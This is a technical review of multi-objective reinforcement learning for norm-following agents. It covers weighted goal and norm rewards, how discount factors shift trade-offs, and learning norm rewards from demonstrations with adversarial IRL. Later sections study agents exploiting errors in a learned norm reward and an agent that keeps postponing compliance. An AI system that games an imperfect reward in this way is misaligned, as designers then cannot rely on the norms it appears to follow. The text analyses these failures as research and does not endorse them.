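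The survey by Roijers and colleagues already contained most of the correction. They show that mixtures of policies from a CCS can reach the whole front, and that Pareto-optimal policies outside the CCS matter only if preferences are nonlinear and randomisation is ruled out. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) repeats the result. Luo and Pappas prove that these mixtures need at most K deterministic policies for K objectives, so two are enough for one goal and one norm.

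Lu and colleagues suggest another remedy, adding a bonus for randomness to every component of the reward so that ties disappear. For example, the robot might choose between B and C before each run and receive a bonus of 0.1 times the entropy (unpredictability) of its choice. The best probability of choosing B is then 1/(1 + exp((7w − 5)/0.1)). This equals 73% at w = 0.70, 50% at w = 5/7 and 25% at w = 0.73, so the probability falls steeply but no longer jumps, and each weight has a single best mixture. The term −log π(a | s) in Peschl's 2021 objective should have a similar smoothing effect, although its strength grows with w because it is part of the norm reward. However, the bonus also makes the agent randomise where doing so has no other benefit.

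Whether randomising is acceptable depends on the norm. Roijers and colleagues mention medical treatment as a case where it may be unethical. A robot that rescues people on 60% of its runs and ignores them on the rest may have a good average, but that average doesn't help the people it ignores. If randomising is unacceptable, an agent can sometimes reach intermediate trade-offs by varying its actions over time. In an example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from earlier work, there is a single state with three actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With γ = 0.9, always taking the third action gives (10, 10), while alternating between the first two gives about (15.8, 14.2).

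### A constant price for breaking a norm

For a given w, one unit of norm return is worth β units of goal return, however much of either the agent already has. This is a natural assumption for commodities. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, a mine produces several minerals, and the weights are their prices per kilo. According to *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), linear utility functions apply when each objective is a resource that people can buy or sell on an open market.

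When one of the objectives is a norm, the same assumption lets a large enough goal reward outweigh a violation. Suppose the goal return of A increases while its norm return stays at 0. With w = 0.5, the robot switches from B to A once A's goal return exceeds 13. With w = 0.9, the best alternative to A is C, and the threshold is 74. With w = 0.99, it is 794. A higher weight raises the threshold, but the threshold is finite for every w below 1. If the goal reward has an upper limit, a large enough weight can raise the threshold above any goal return A can achieve.

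Peschl gives a small example in which a robot has to find its way around a wall, and the designer wants it to avoid bumping into the wall too often. Even with a penalty for each bump, the robot may bump into the wall more often if that gets it to its destination sooner.

A weighted sum trades goal reward against norm reward at a constant rate, but the amount of goal reward needed to offset a violation can vary. If the state records how many violations have already occurred, the norm reward can penalize the second more than the first. In the warehouse, it could reward the last rescue more than the others, to discourage the robot from leaving one person behind. This makes the model more flexible, but a large enough gain in goal reward can still outweigh any violation.

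The weighted sum also trades average returns against each other. A policy with a norm return of 6 on every run has the same score as one that alternates between 12 and 0, provided their goal returns are equal. Singh and colleagues object that good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another. They trained agents in Craftax, a survival game, and compared those with similar average game returns. Agents trained with a weighted sum committed an average of 2.2 violations in the worst tenth of their episodes, while agents trained to stay within a budget of one violation per episode committed 1.04. The average return and the average number of violations did not reveal this difference. No statistic linear in the occupancy measure can, because such statistics do not depend on how violations are distributed over runs.

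The main defence of the weighted sum is that trade-offs are hard to avoid. Peschl argues that ethical decisions require people to balance their own goals against a broader normative component, whether or not they do so explicitly. Anyone who chooses B from the table has decided that gaining 6 units of norm return is worth losing 3 units of goal return, but that gaining 2 more is not worth losing another 5. The weight makes this decision visible, so other people can criticise and change it. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, support multi-objective rewards partly because a single reward can hide such trade-offs.

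Using the same weights everywhere also prevents waste. If the robot spends 20 steps on one rescue but refuses to spend 5 on another, it could swap the two decisions, save as many people and have 15 more steps for its goal. An agent with constant weights never misses such an improvement. Refusing all trade-offs is impractical, because a delivery robot could hardly enter a crowded street if no amount of goal reward could justify even a small risk of hurting someone.

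The objection is that some norms should not be traded off against a goal at all. Ghasemi and Crowley point out that moral objectives typically have no common numerical scale. Without one, the relative weights are the designer's choice and don't measure anything that existed beforehand. In Dargasz's delivery robot example, if pushing someone off the bridge carries only a finite penalty, a sufficiently urgent parcel justifies it. Most people would say that the parcel's urgency is the wrong kind of reason to push someone. A larger penalty makes the push rarer, but the robot still decides by weighing it against the urgency of the parcel.

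How serious this is depends on what the norm demands. People do weigh norms about helping against other uses of their time and effort, so a weight describes these norms reasonably well. Prohibitions fit the model much less well. Constraints and priority orderings suit them better, because they let a designer put a norm ahead of the goal without specifying how much goal reward would make up for breaking it. Ghasemi and Crowley propose combining weights with a filter that applies non-negotiable rules first. In the table, a rule requiring a norm return of at least 5 would remove A, and the weights would then be used only to choose between the remaining policies.

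## What the discount factor does

The weights apply to returns that the discount factor γ has already shrunk. If the harm from a violation comes long after the agent benefits from it, the agent may commit the violation even though the norm has a high weight. The discount factor therefore affects the trade-off between goal and norm, although it is not part of the preference vector.

### Violations with a delayed cost

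Suppose a robot can save time by leaving a fire door open. Doing so earns a goal reward of 1 immediately, but 20 steps later a fire spreads and the norm reward is −5. With w = 0.5, the robot compares 1 with 5γ²⁰. At γ = 0.9 the harm counts for 0.61, so the robot leaves the door open. At γ = 0.99 it counts for 4.09, and the robot closes the door. The decision switches at γ ≈ 0.923, where 5γ²⁰ = 1.

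A designer who cannot change γ can raise the norm weight instead. The robot closes the door if 5wγ²⁰ is greater than 1 − w, which means that w must exceed 1/(1 + 5γ²⁰). This is about 0.62 at γ = 0.9 and 0.20 at γ = 0.99. The weight needed also depends on the delay:

| Delay of the harm | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 20 steps | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
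| 50 steps | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 100 steps | 0.9999 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

No single weight can make up for a low γ at every delay. At γ = 0.9, a weight of 0.975 is just enough to deter the robot when the harm comes after 50 steps. At the same weight, the robot would give up 195 units of goal reward to avoid an equal but immediate harm.

Only the time between the gain and the harm matters. If both happen 100 steps later than in the example, they shrink by the same factor and the robot makes the same choice. So with one γ for all components and fixed weights, a plan that is best today remains best as the robot carries it out.

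A higher γ can make an agent less compliant when the violation comes before the gain. In the burning building, the fire can trap the agent one step before it would collect its next object. With a penalty of p for the burning room, always pressing on is worth (1 − 0.2γp)/(1 − 0.8γ²) at the start. Leaving is worth 1, so pressing on is better whenever p is below 4γ. If the penalty is 3.8, an agent with γ = 0.9 leaves after the first object, while an agent with γ = 0.99 goes back into the fire.

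### The effective horizon

The factors 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 100 steps at 0.99 and 1,000 steps at 0.999. A reward at the horizon keeps a little over a third of its value, and rewards beyond it still count. For example, the effective horizon is 13 steps at γ = 0.923, but the harm from the open door, which comes after 20 steps, is large enough to balance the gain.

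The discount factor γ can also be interpreted as the probability that a run continues after each step. Such a run lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, and its expected undiscounted total equals the discounted return of a run that never ends. In *Mixed Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz mention this use of discounting in reliability engineering, where systems eventually fail. They also give the economic reason for discounting, which is that money received now can earn a return.

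Neither reason applies easily to norms. An injury is no less serious because it happens 20 steps later. The chance that the robot breaks down first matters only if the breakdown would prevent the harm, and a fire door the robot has left open stays open after the robot stops working.

Researchers often have technical reasons for discounting. *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes γ simply as a way to make the return converge. A lower γ also speeds up planning. Each round of value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so reducing that error to a hundredth of its initial size takes at most 44 rounds at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99, and 4,603 at 0.999. A designer who lowers γ to save computation also changes which violations the agent will accept.

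Setting γ = 1 removes the preference for earlier rewards. This works for runs of fixed length, and also for runs that are certain to end and have finite expected totals. In the burning building, an agent that always continues collects five objects on average before the fire traps it, so the policy is worth 5 − p at γ = 1.

For a run that never ends, the designer could use the average reward per step instead of the total, but any finite number of violations has no effect on an average over infinitely many steps. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017) examines finer criteria that can distinguish between policies with the same average. One of them, 0-discount optimality, compares two policies by the difference between their discounted returns as γ approaches 1. Another, overtaking optimality, compares running totals over ever longer periods, but some problems have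 no optimal policy under this criterion.

### Separate discount factors for goal and norm

A designer might want a short horizon for the goal and a long one for the norm. *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019) allows this by defining a MOMDP with a separate discount factor for each reward component, but notes that most of the literature assumes equal factors. Weng, for instance, uses a single γ. *Intelligent Autonomous Intersection Management* (2022) uses separate factors for traffic control in a version of Q-learning, an RL algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state.

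Suppose the goal has a discount factor of 0.95 and the norm has 0.99. The agent then maximises the expected value of

Σ [(1 − w)·0.95ᵗ r_goal + w·0.99ᵗ r_norm] = Σ 0.95ᵗ [(1 − w) r_goal + w·(0.99/0.95)ᵗ r_norm]

The expression on the right has a single discount factor, but the norm's weight relative to the goal's grows by 4.2% per step. After 50 steps, this relative weight is about 7.9 times its starting value, so a robot that starts with w = 0.1 behaves as if w were 0.47.

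The combined reward for an action therefore depends on the time as well as the state, so it is not the reward function of an ordinary stationary MDP. The best policy can also depend on the time. For example, two identical robots in the same state might act differently only because one started 50 steps earlier.

White's *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982) considered policies that change over time in the search for efficient solutions. Such policies are relevant even with linear weights when the rewards have separate discount factors, because there is then no guarantee that some stationary policy is optimal.

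Maximizing a weighted sum of rewards with different discount factors becomes an ordinary discounted problem if the state includes the time. The enlarged problem has infinitely many states, but Feinberg and Shwartz's *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that if the original problem has finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy stops changing after a finite number of steps. The paper also gives an algorithm for computing such a policy.

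In the example, the norm's relative weight eventually becomes so large that no possible goal gain can make up for even the smallest avoidable loss of norm return. The agent then maximises the norm return and uses the goal only to break ties. If the norm had the lower discount factor, the agent would eventually use the norm only to break ties. In an endless run, the discount factors therefore determine which component eventually takes priority, and positive weights affect only how soon this happens.

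*Markov decision processes with exponentially representable discounting* (2009) extends this result to a wider class of discount functions and reports that, outside this class, there is in general no optimal policy that eventually stops changing. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* covers agents that must also satisfy constraints, where each constraint has its own discount factors. If the constraints can be met, there is an optimal policy that randomises only during an initial period and is fixed and deterministic afterwards.

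### Always complying from tomorrow

An example by Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows how separate discount factors can go wrong. At every step an agent chooses between play, which earns 0.5, and work, which earns 0.3. Play has a discount factor of 0.5 and work has 0.9, and the agent adds the two returns with equal weights. Four of its possible plans have these values:

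| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. But if the agent replans at the next step with the original weights, it faces the same table and again chooses to play once before working. It therefore postpones work at every step and ends up with the worst of the four plans. If play stands for the goal and work for the norm, the agent keeps pursuing the goal while always planning to comply with the norm from the next step on.

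Randomising does not solve the problem, because a stationary policy that plays with probability q at every step is worth 3 − 2q, which is at most 3.00. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* showed more generally that a stationary policy can fall short of the optimum by a fixed amount, even if it randomises.

The problem gets worse if the agent values work by its long-run average. Each additional step of play then adds a little to the play return without lowering the average reward from work, as long as the agent eventually starts working. If it never starts, it loses the whole average reward of 0.3. The agent can improve any plan that eventually settles on work by playing a little longer first, so no plan is optimal. Feinberg and Shwartz warn that optimal policies may not exist for such mixtures of discounted and average rewards.

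Pitis proves that the conflict is general. If objectives can have different discount factors, no method of combining them meets all of his requirements. He assumes that each objective's ranking of uncertain outcomes follows expected utility, and requires the same of the combined ranking. Today's ranking of tomorrow's options must also agree with tomorrow's ranking, and two options that are equally good for every objective must be equally good overall. The method must work for any set of objectives and give each of them some influence.

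The core of the proof uses a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, by which the requirements of expected utility and equal treatment imply that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, plus a constant. Suppose the agent could follow either of two policies from the next step on, and they have the same goal return but norm returns that differ by Δ. If the agent discounts the norm return first and then multiplies it by the norm's weight w, the difference is worth w·γ_norm·Δ today. If it computes the combined value at the next step and discounts that, the difference is worth w·γ_combined·Δ. The two results must be equal, so γ_combined = γ_norm. The same comparison for two policies that differ only in goal return gives γ_combined = γ_goal, so the goal and the norm must have the same discount factor.

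When they do, the conflict disappears, and Pitis sees his results as a justification for linear scalarisation. That justification assumes the axioms of expected utility theory, including continuity, which rules out giving one objective absolute priority over others. Someone who believes that no amount of goal reward can justify a certain act would reject the continuity axiom.

When objectives have different discount factors, Pitis proposes multiplying each objective's weight by its discount factor after every step. In the example, the weights after one step of play are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing once more before working is now worth 2.68, while working immediately is worth 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan. The agent stores only one extra number per objective. When the discount factors are constant, these numbers depend only on the time, so the method amounts to adding a clock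 to the state, as Feinberg and Shwartz do. Pitis also allows discount factors that depend on the state and action, in which case a clock is not enough.

This makes the agent consistent, but it lets the preferences of the first step control every later step. Pitis considers this a strong argument against strict consistency over long periods and suggests two compromises. The agent can return to its original weights every N steps, or it can mix a small share of the original weights into the current ones at every step. In the example, returning to the original weights makes the agent play once every N steps, while mixing in a small enough share lets it play once and work from then on. The difference matters for norms because an agent that resets its weights every 20 steps might break a norm every 20 steps.

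Pitis leaves open whether there is an objectively correct discount factor that all objectives should share. The designer of a single agent can avoid the problem by imposing one, as Peschl does.

### The discount factor inside a learned norm reward

Learning the norm reward introduces γ in another place. AIRL, which trains a classifier to tell demonstrations from the agent's behaviour and derives a reward from it, represents the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as

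f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where g and h are neural networks. The terms with h are the shaping terms discussed earlier. They cancel, apart from −h(s₀), only if the agent later trains on f with the same γ. With a different discount factor γ′, the shaping terms add up to

Σ γ′ᵗ [γh(sₜ₊₁) − h(sₜ)]

= Σ γ′ᵗ [γ′h(sₜ₊₁) − h(sₜ)] + Σ γ′ᵗ (γ − γ′) h(sₜ₊₁)

= −h(s₀) + Σ γ′ᵗ (γ − γ′) h(sₜ₊₁)

if the run never ends and h is bounded. The agent behaves as if it earned an additional reward of (γ − γ′)h(sₜ₊₁) at each step. This can change the ranking of policies, because the agent's actions influence which states it visits.

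The effect can be large. Suppose a worker one step away is waiting for help, γ = 0.999, and g is 1 in the state immediately after a rescue and 0 in all other states. Let h be the value of each state for a demonstrator who goes straight to the worker. Then h is 0.999 while the worker waits, 1 immediately after the rescue and 0 after that. A robot that rescues the worker at once receives f = 0 at every step, while one that never does receives 0.999·0.999 − 0.999, or about −0.001, at every step.

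With γ′ = 0.999, these small penalties add up to about −1, so the rescue is worth 1, as it should be. With γ′ = 0.9, they add up to only −0.01. The learned reward looks the same, but the robot gives up only a hundredth as much goal return for the rescue. To compensate, the designer would have to multiply β, the ratio of the norm weight to the goal weight, by 100.

A trained network may divide the reward between g and h differently, so the size of the effect is hard to predict. If training has separated the two parts well, the designer can drop h and use g alone with a new discount factor. Otherwise, it is safer to repeat the AIRL training with the discount factor the agent will use. Peschl avoids the mismatch by using the same γ for both AIRL and the later training on the learned reward.

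Runs of fixed length cause a similar problem even when the discount factors match, because the term γᵀh(s_T) remains after T steps unless h is zero in the final state. In the example with one worker, a run of 75 steps with γ = γ′ = 0.999 would reduce the penalty for never rescuing the worker from 1 to about 0.07. Setting h to zero at the end of the run can prevent this.

### Discounted training and undiscounted results

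Agents train on discounted returns, but people usually judge them by undiscounted counts. Singh and colleagues count violations per episode, and Peschl reports the number of people saved and the time spent on the goal tile. The two measures can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy commits a single violation at the start, and another commits three violations after 50 steps. At γ = 0.95, the three late violations have a discounted total of 0.23, compared with 1 for the early violation, so the agent prefers the second policy if the goal returns are equal.

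The disagreement is small if γ is close enough to 1 for the length of the run. A reward at the end of a 75-step run keeps at least 90% of its value if γ is about 0.9986 or higher. For a run of 10,000 steps, γ must be about 0.99999 or higher. Training may become harder as γ rises, and Pitis notes that several researchers have studied discounting as an aid to optimisation or a form of regularisation.

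Peschl's original two-page paper omits γ from the formula that combines the goal reward with the learned norm reward, and gives no value for it. In the appendix to his thesis, Peschl lists γ = 0.999 for every experiment in both test environments, including those with a competing method that learns from human comparisons alone. The effective horizon is therefore 1,000 steps, while an episode in the thesis version of the warehouse lasts 75. A reward in the last step still counts for 93% of its value, so the agent optimises almost the same quantities that Peschl reports. The warehouse results therefore provide little evidence about how the method handles delayed violations at a lower γ, and a norm weight that works there may be too low for an agent that discounts more heavily.

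## Learning the norm reward from demonstrations

The examples so far took the norm reward as given. Learning it from demonstrations is difficult because many different rewards fit the same behaviour.

### From behaviour to a reward

Suppose the demonstrators in the warehouse walk from worker to worker and pick each one up. A reward of 1 or 50 per rescue would explain this. So would a reward of 0 for everything, since every policy is then optimal. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) distinguish two sources of ambiguity: many optimal policies can explain a set of demonstrations, and many rewards can explain an optimal policy.

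Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, resolves the first ambiguity and narrows down the second. It assumes that demonstrators choose partly at random but favour trajectories with a high reward. If f is the reward, the probability of a trajectory τ is

p_f(τ) = μ(s₀) · Π P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) exp(f(sₜ, aₜ)) / Z

Here μ(s₀) is the probability of the starting state, the product runs over all steps, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm finds the f that maximizes the probability of the recorded trajectories.

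A single decision shows how this works. A demonstrator passes a worker and either helps or walks on, and 90% of the recordings show help. The best fit satisfies

exp(f(help)) / (exp(f(help)) + exp(f(walk on))) = 0.9

so f(help) − f(walk on) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. A reward of zero no longer fits, because it predicts that only half the demonstrators help. A difference of 50 doesn't fit either, because it predicts practically no exceptions. But adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing, and in longer problems the shaping terms discussed earlier also remain undetermined.

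The size of the learned reward therefore depends on how consistently people behave, which may differ from how much they care. If 99% of the recordings show someone helping, the difference is 4.6. If all of them do, the fit keeps improving as the difference grows, so no finite difference is best.

When transitions are random, the formula overestimates the probability of lucky outcomes. If an action leads to a reward of 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the lucky outcome a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. Fu and colleagues build on a later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, in which rewards affect only the demonstrators' choices.

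### Adversarial IRL

Fitting f directly requires Z, which is a sum over every possible trajectory. With nine actions and 75 steps, the warehouse has about 4 × 10⁷¹ sequences of actions from each starting position. AIRL avoids this sum by training a policy and a classifier, called the discriminator, against each other. The discriminator estimates the probability that a given step came from a demonstration and not from the agent:

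D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

Training the discriminator changes only f, since the algorithm already knows the agent's probability π(a | s) of taking the action. The method repeats four steps:

1. The agent follows its current policy, and the algorithm records the trajectories.
2. The algorithm adjusts f to reduce the loss −E_demo[log D] − E_π[log(1 − D)]. The first term is large when D is low for demonstrated steps, and the second is large when D is high for the agent's own steps.
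3. Each of the agent's steps receives the reward log D − log(1 − D).
4. An RL algorithm, PPO in Peschl's case, uses these rewards to update the policy.

The reward in the third step has a simple form. Since 1 − D = π/(exp f + π), dividing D by 1 − D gives exp(f)/π, and therefore

log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π

If exp(f) is 0.6 for some action and the agent takes it with probability π = 0.2, then D is 0.75 and the reward is ln 3 ≈ 1.1. The agent learns to take the action more often, and the reward falls to zero when π reaches 0.6. Over a whole run, the agent maximises E[Σ (f − log π)], the expected sum of f plus a bonus for randomness. Demonstrators maximise the same quantity under the maximum-entropy model.

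In several places, Peschl's thesis gives the reward as log D + log(1 − D). The plus sign is probably a misprint, because the surrounding text describes the maximum-entropy objective and the later paper by Peschl and colleagues has log D − log(1 − D). An implementation based on the thesis would need the minus sign. With a plus sign, the reward is highest at D = 0.5, so the agent would earn less for an action that the demonstrators clearly favour than for one that gives the classifier no evidence either way.

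If training succeeds completely, the agent behaves exactly like the demonstrators and the classifier does no better than chance. D is then 0.5 everywhere, so exp(f) equals π, and f(s, a) is the logarithm of the probability that a demonstrator would take action a in state s. In the example above, f is −0.1 for helping and −2.3 for walking on, which again gives a difference of 2.2.

This is an advantage over generative adversarial imitation learning, an earlier method with a similar structure. Fu and colleagues point out that that method's classifier also ends up at 0.5 everywhere, which makes it useless as a reward. In AIRL, the information remains in f because the formula for D includes π separately.

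### Adding the goal reward

To combine the norm with the goal, Peschl changes only the policy update. The agent now maximises

E_π[Σ (w·(f − log π) + (1 − w)·r₀)]

where r₀ is the goal reward. The norm part of this expression measures how far the agent departs from the demonstrators, in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the agent's distribution over trajectories π(τ) and another distribution p(τ), the divergence is

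KL(π ‖ p) = E_π[log π(τ) − log p(τ)]

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is asymmetric because the average is over the agent's own trajectories. Suppose the demonstrators turn left half the time and right half the time. An agent that always turns left has a divergence of only ln 2 ≈ 0.7. If instead the demonstrators do something only once in a million runs, an agent that does it in 10% of its runs has a divergence of about 1.1. This asymmetry mostly suits norms, since ignoring one of several acceptable options adds less to the divergence than doing something almost nobody does.

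The agent's probability of a trajectory is π(τ) = μ(s₀) · Π P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) π(aₜ | sₜ). The starting and transition probabilities also appear in p_f, so they cancel:

KL(π ‖ p_f) = E_π[Σ (log π − f)] + log Z

Rearranging this and multiplying by w gives the norm part of the update, and the whole objective becomes

(1 − w)·E_π[Σ r₀] − w·KL(π ‖ p_f) + w·log Z

The last term is constant when f is fixed. The KL term is the penalty mentioned earlier for departing from the model that the algorithm has fitted to the demonstrators' behaviour.

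The penalty is weaker than it may sound. When transitions are deterministic, the best policy's distribution over trajectories is the demonstrators' distribution with each probability multiplied by exp(G₀/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here G₀ is the trajectory's total goal reward and β = w/(1 − w). At w = 0.1, 20 extra steps on the goal tile add 2 to G₀, which multiplies the trajectory's probability by e¹⁸, or about 66 million, before rescaling. After such an increase, a trajectory remains unlikely only if it was extremely rare among the demonstrators.

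The identity is exact only at γ = 1, because the divergence counts every step of a trajectory equally. It is still a good approximation at γ = 0.999 with trajectories of 75 steps. At γ = 0.9, a step that comes 20 moves into the trajectory would count for only 12% in the update but fully in the divergence. Fu and colleagues also omit discounting when deriving their results for AIRL, to keep the proof simple.

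The identity also requires the randomness bonus, −log π, to have the same coefficient as f. With a different coefficient c, the agent stays close to a distorted version of the demonstrators, whose reward is (w/c)·f. Peschl and colleagues train on the weighted sum with an entropy coefficient of 0.25, whatever the weights are. If the bonus works as in the formula, an action that the demonstrators choose ten times as often as another is only 2.5 times as likely in the distorted version at w = 0.1, but almost 1,600 times as likely at w = 0.8. Without the bonus, the agent searches for the trajectories with the highest total reward, which can be quite unlike typical human behaviour.

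### Do the demonstrators need to pursue the goal?

Peschl's claim that demonstrators can safely neglect the goal holds only for some ways of neglecting it. The learned reward f reflects what the demonstrators avoid but not why they avoid it.

The designer sometimes wants f to penalise what demonstrators avoid. In *Delivery*, a larger test environment, a robot carries packages across a 16 by 16 grid that also contains dirty tiles, breakable vases and people who need help. The demonstrators step around the vases, and policies trained with AIRL learn to do the same without anyone labelling the vases as fragile. But f would also penalise visits to the goal tile if demonstrators stayed away from it.

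Some of this avoidance is harmless. Walking to the goal tile while workers are still lost delays their rescue, so demonstrators rarely do it, and f is low for the steps that lead there. In the ideal case, f equals the demonstrators' true reward plus shaping terms that cancel. If the true reward for standing on the tile is zero, adding r₀ to f has the same effect as adding r₀ to the true reward. The agent is then penalized only for delaying rescues, as it should be.

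The difference shows after the last rescue. Suppose a robot stands next to the goal tile with 20 steps left, so that moving onto it is worth about 2 in goal reward. If the demonstrators then move at random, they step onto the tile as often as onto any other cell, and f is no lower for that move than for any other. If they step onto it only a hundredth as often, f is lower by ln 100 ≈ 4.6 for that move. Ignoring the entropy bonus, the robot then goes to the tile only if w is below 0.30. If demonstrators who reach the tile also leave immediately, staying may carry a further penalty of 4.6 at every step, and w would have to be below about 0.02 for the robot to go there.

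In the thesis, the demonstrator is a PPO agent. Peschl rewarded it only for rescues, with 1 for each, so it was indifferent to the goal tile by design. He also added an entropy bonus to make it somewhat random, as people are. The agents he then trained could combine rescues with time on the tile, which supports his claim for demonstrators who are indifferent to the goal but is weak evidence for those who have reasons to avoid it. People in a burning warehouse would probably head for the exit once everyone was safe, and an f learned from them would make the robot reluctant to stay and fight the fire.

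A designer can test for this by comparing f for a step onto the goal tile with f for a step onto an ordinary empty cell, in states where all workers are safe. It would also help to include some demonstrations in which people pursue the goal, even badly, to show that being near the goal is compatible with the norm.

### One loop or two steps

The 2021 paper uses a single training loop, in which the classifier compares the demonstrators with the agent that pursues both the goal and the norm. This saves training time but changes what f means. AIRL ends with D = 0.5 everywhere only if the agent can become indistinguishable from the demonstrators, and an agent that also earns r₀ has an incentive to behave differently.

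Let d_E(s) and d_π(s) be the shares of time that the demonstrators and the agent spend in state s, and π_E the demonstrators' policy. The best possible classifier then has

f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + log(d_E(s)/d_π(s))

The second term is negative wherever the agent spends more time than the demonstrators do. If the demonstrators average one step per run on the goal tile and the agent spends 40, the term there is about −3.7. At w = 0.1, it subtracts 0.37 per step on the tile, while the goal reward adds 0.09. So even if the demonstrators are indifferent to the tile, the classifier learns that standing on it is typical of the agent, and f penalises it.

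The identity with the KL divergence doesn't prevent this. It holds for the current f, but f and Z keep changing as the agent trains. With a perfect classifier, the norm part of the reward depends on how differently the agent and the demonstrators divide their time among states and actions, including time spent on the goal. In the Peschl paper, the effect was too weak to stop the agent from pursuing its goal at w = 0.1. Real classifiers are imperfect, and this one learned from only one million steps of experience.

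In the two-step version from the thesis, Peschl first runs ordinary AIRL for three million steps without a goal reward, so the agent can match the demonstrators and the second term can disappear. He then freezes f and trains a new policy on the weighted sum for six million steps. All weights share the same f, so differences between the agents come from the weights and from chance in training. In the single loop, each weight produces its own f, so agents trained with w = 0.1 and w = 0.2 also have different norm rewards.

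### How many demonstrations are enough

Peschl recorded sets of 10, 50, 500 and 2,000 demonstrations from his rescuing agent and ran AIRL on each set with three random seeds. Imitation succeeded every time, and even with 10 demonstrations the new policies learned to save nearly all six workers.

By the end of training, the classifier should be right about half the time, because the agent then behaves much like the demonstrator. With 10 or 50 demonstrations, it instead recognised almost all of the agent's steps. The robot and workers start at random positions, which gives about 58 million possible layouts if they all start in different cells. A classifier that has memorised the ten demonstrated layouts can attribute any other run to the agent, whatever the agent does in it. With 500 demonstrations, the classifier's accuracy on the agent's steps fell to about 50%. Some overfitting remained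 even with 2,000, where it still identified demonstrated steps slightly more often than chance.

Imitation probably still worked because the agent cannot change the layout. If f is low for every action in an unfamiliar layout, the agent's return is lower, but the best action doesn't change. The remaining differences in f between actions were enough for the agent to learn to rescue people.

Those differences matter more once f becomes part of a weighted sum. In Peschl's test, smaller demonstration sets led to learned rewards with larger absolute values, which varied widely between seeds even with identical demonstrations. This resembles the case where every recording shows help and the difference in reward can grow without limit. A weight that works with one f may therefore fail with another unless the designer normalises the learned reward.

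The other experiments used very different numbers of demonstrations. The 2021 paper used 10 and the *Emergency* experiment of Peschl and colleagues used 50, both in the range where the thesis found memorisation. For *Delivery*, Peschl and colleagues used 1,000 demonstrations from each of two demonstrators and cut the classifier's learning rate to a tenth to reduce overfitting. Its accuracy settled at about 60%. Peschl mentions regularisation and simpler descriptions of the state as further remedies, but left them out of the warehouse test because the agents imitated well enough. Good imitation is a weak test of f, since a designer who wanted only imitation would not need f.

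### Optimising an imperfect norm reward

An agent that maximises a learned reward favours plans whose reward is overestimated as well as plans that are actually good. Suppose 100 plans respect a norm equally well, but f's estimates of their norm returns have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 units too high. The error grows as the agent searches more plans, reaching about 3.9 units with 10,000. At w = 0.5, the agent would give up that much goal return for an improvement in norm return that doesn't exist.

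Errors in f are likely to be largest where the classifier had little data. During AIRL, the classifier is trained on the demonstrations and the steps of an agent learning to imitate them. The goal reward then leads a new agent into other situations, such as long stays on the goal tile while workers are still lost, where the values of f are mostly extrapolated.

The divergence penalty does not prevent this, because it keeps the agent close to p_f, which is defined by f. If f is too high for some strange behaviour, p_f also gives that behaviour a high probability among the demonstrators, so the agent can adopt it without penalty.

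In the single loop, when the agent finds a behaviour that f overrates, that behaviour soon appears among the agent's steps used to train the classifier, and training lowers f for it. A frozen f is not corrected in this way. The designer must therefore choose between a frozen norm reward that the agent can exploit and one trained in the single loop that may come to penalise the pursuit of the goal as a violation.

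Peschl and colleagues report that performance fell when they trained new policies on rewards learned by AIRL. They take this as a sign that the rewards are entangled with the states that the policy trained alongside them visited, and note that Gleave and Habryka found something similar in 2018. The thesis describes the loss in *Delivery* as small enough to ignore. The fall in performance could mean that the agents exploited errors in the reward, or only that the reward gives poor guidance in new states. Either way, f is less reliable for a new agent than its success in imitation suggests.

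Fu and colleagues tested whether learned rewards still work when the environment changes. They learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot that ran forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained it again. Training on a learned reward that depended only on the state led to a score of 130, compared with 316 for training on the true reward and −59 for the policy imitated from the original robot. In small random MDPs with new transition probabilities, a state-only reward led to optimal behaviour, while a reward that depended on both state and action led to behaviour only marginally better than acting at random.

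Peschl doesn't restrict f to the current state. This specific failure shouldn't affect his warehouse, because the transitions are the same in both stages, but it could affect a robot that learns a norm in one building and works in another.

### Learning several norm rewards

When demonstrators disagree, Peschl and colleagues run AIRL separately for each group, which requires knowing who produced which demonstration. They admit that this may be infeasible for large real datasets and suggest that an algorithm could sort the demonstrations by type of behaviour instead.

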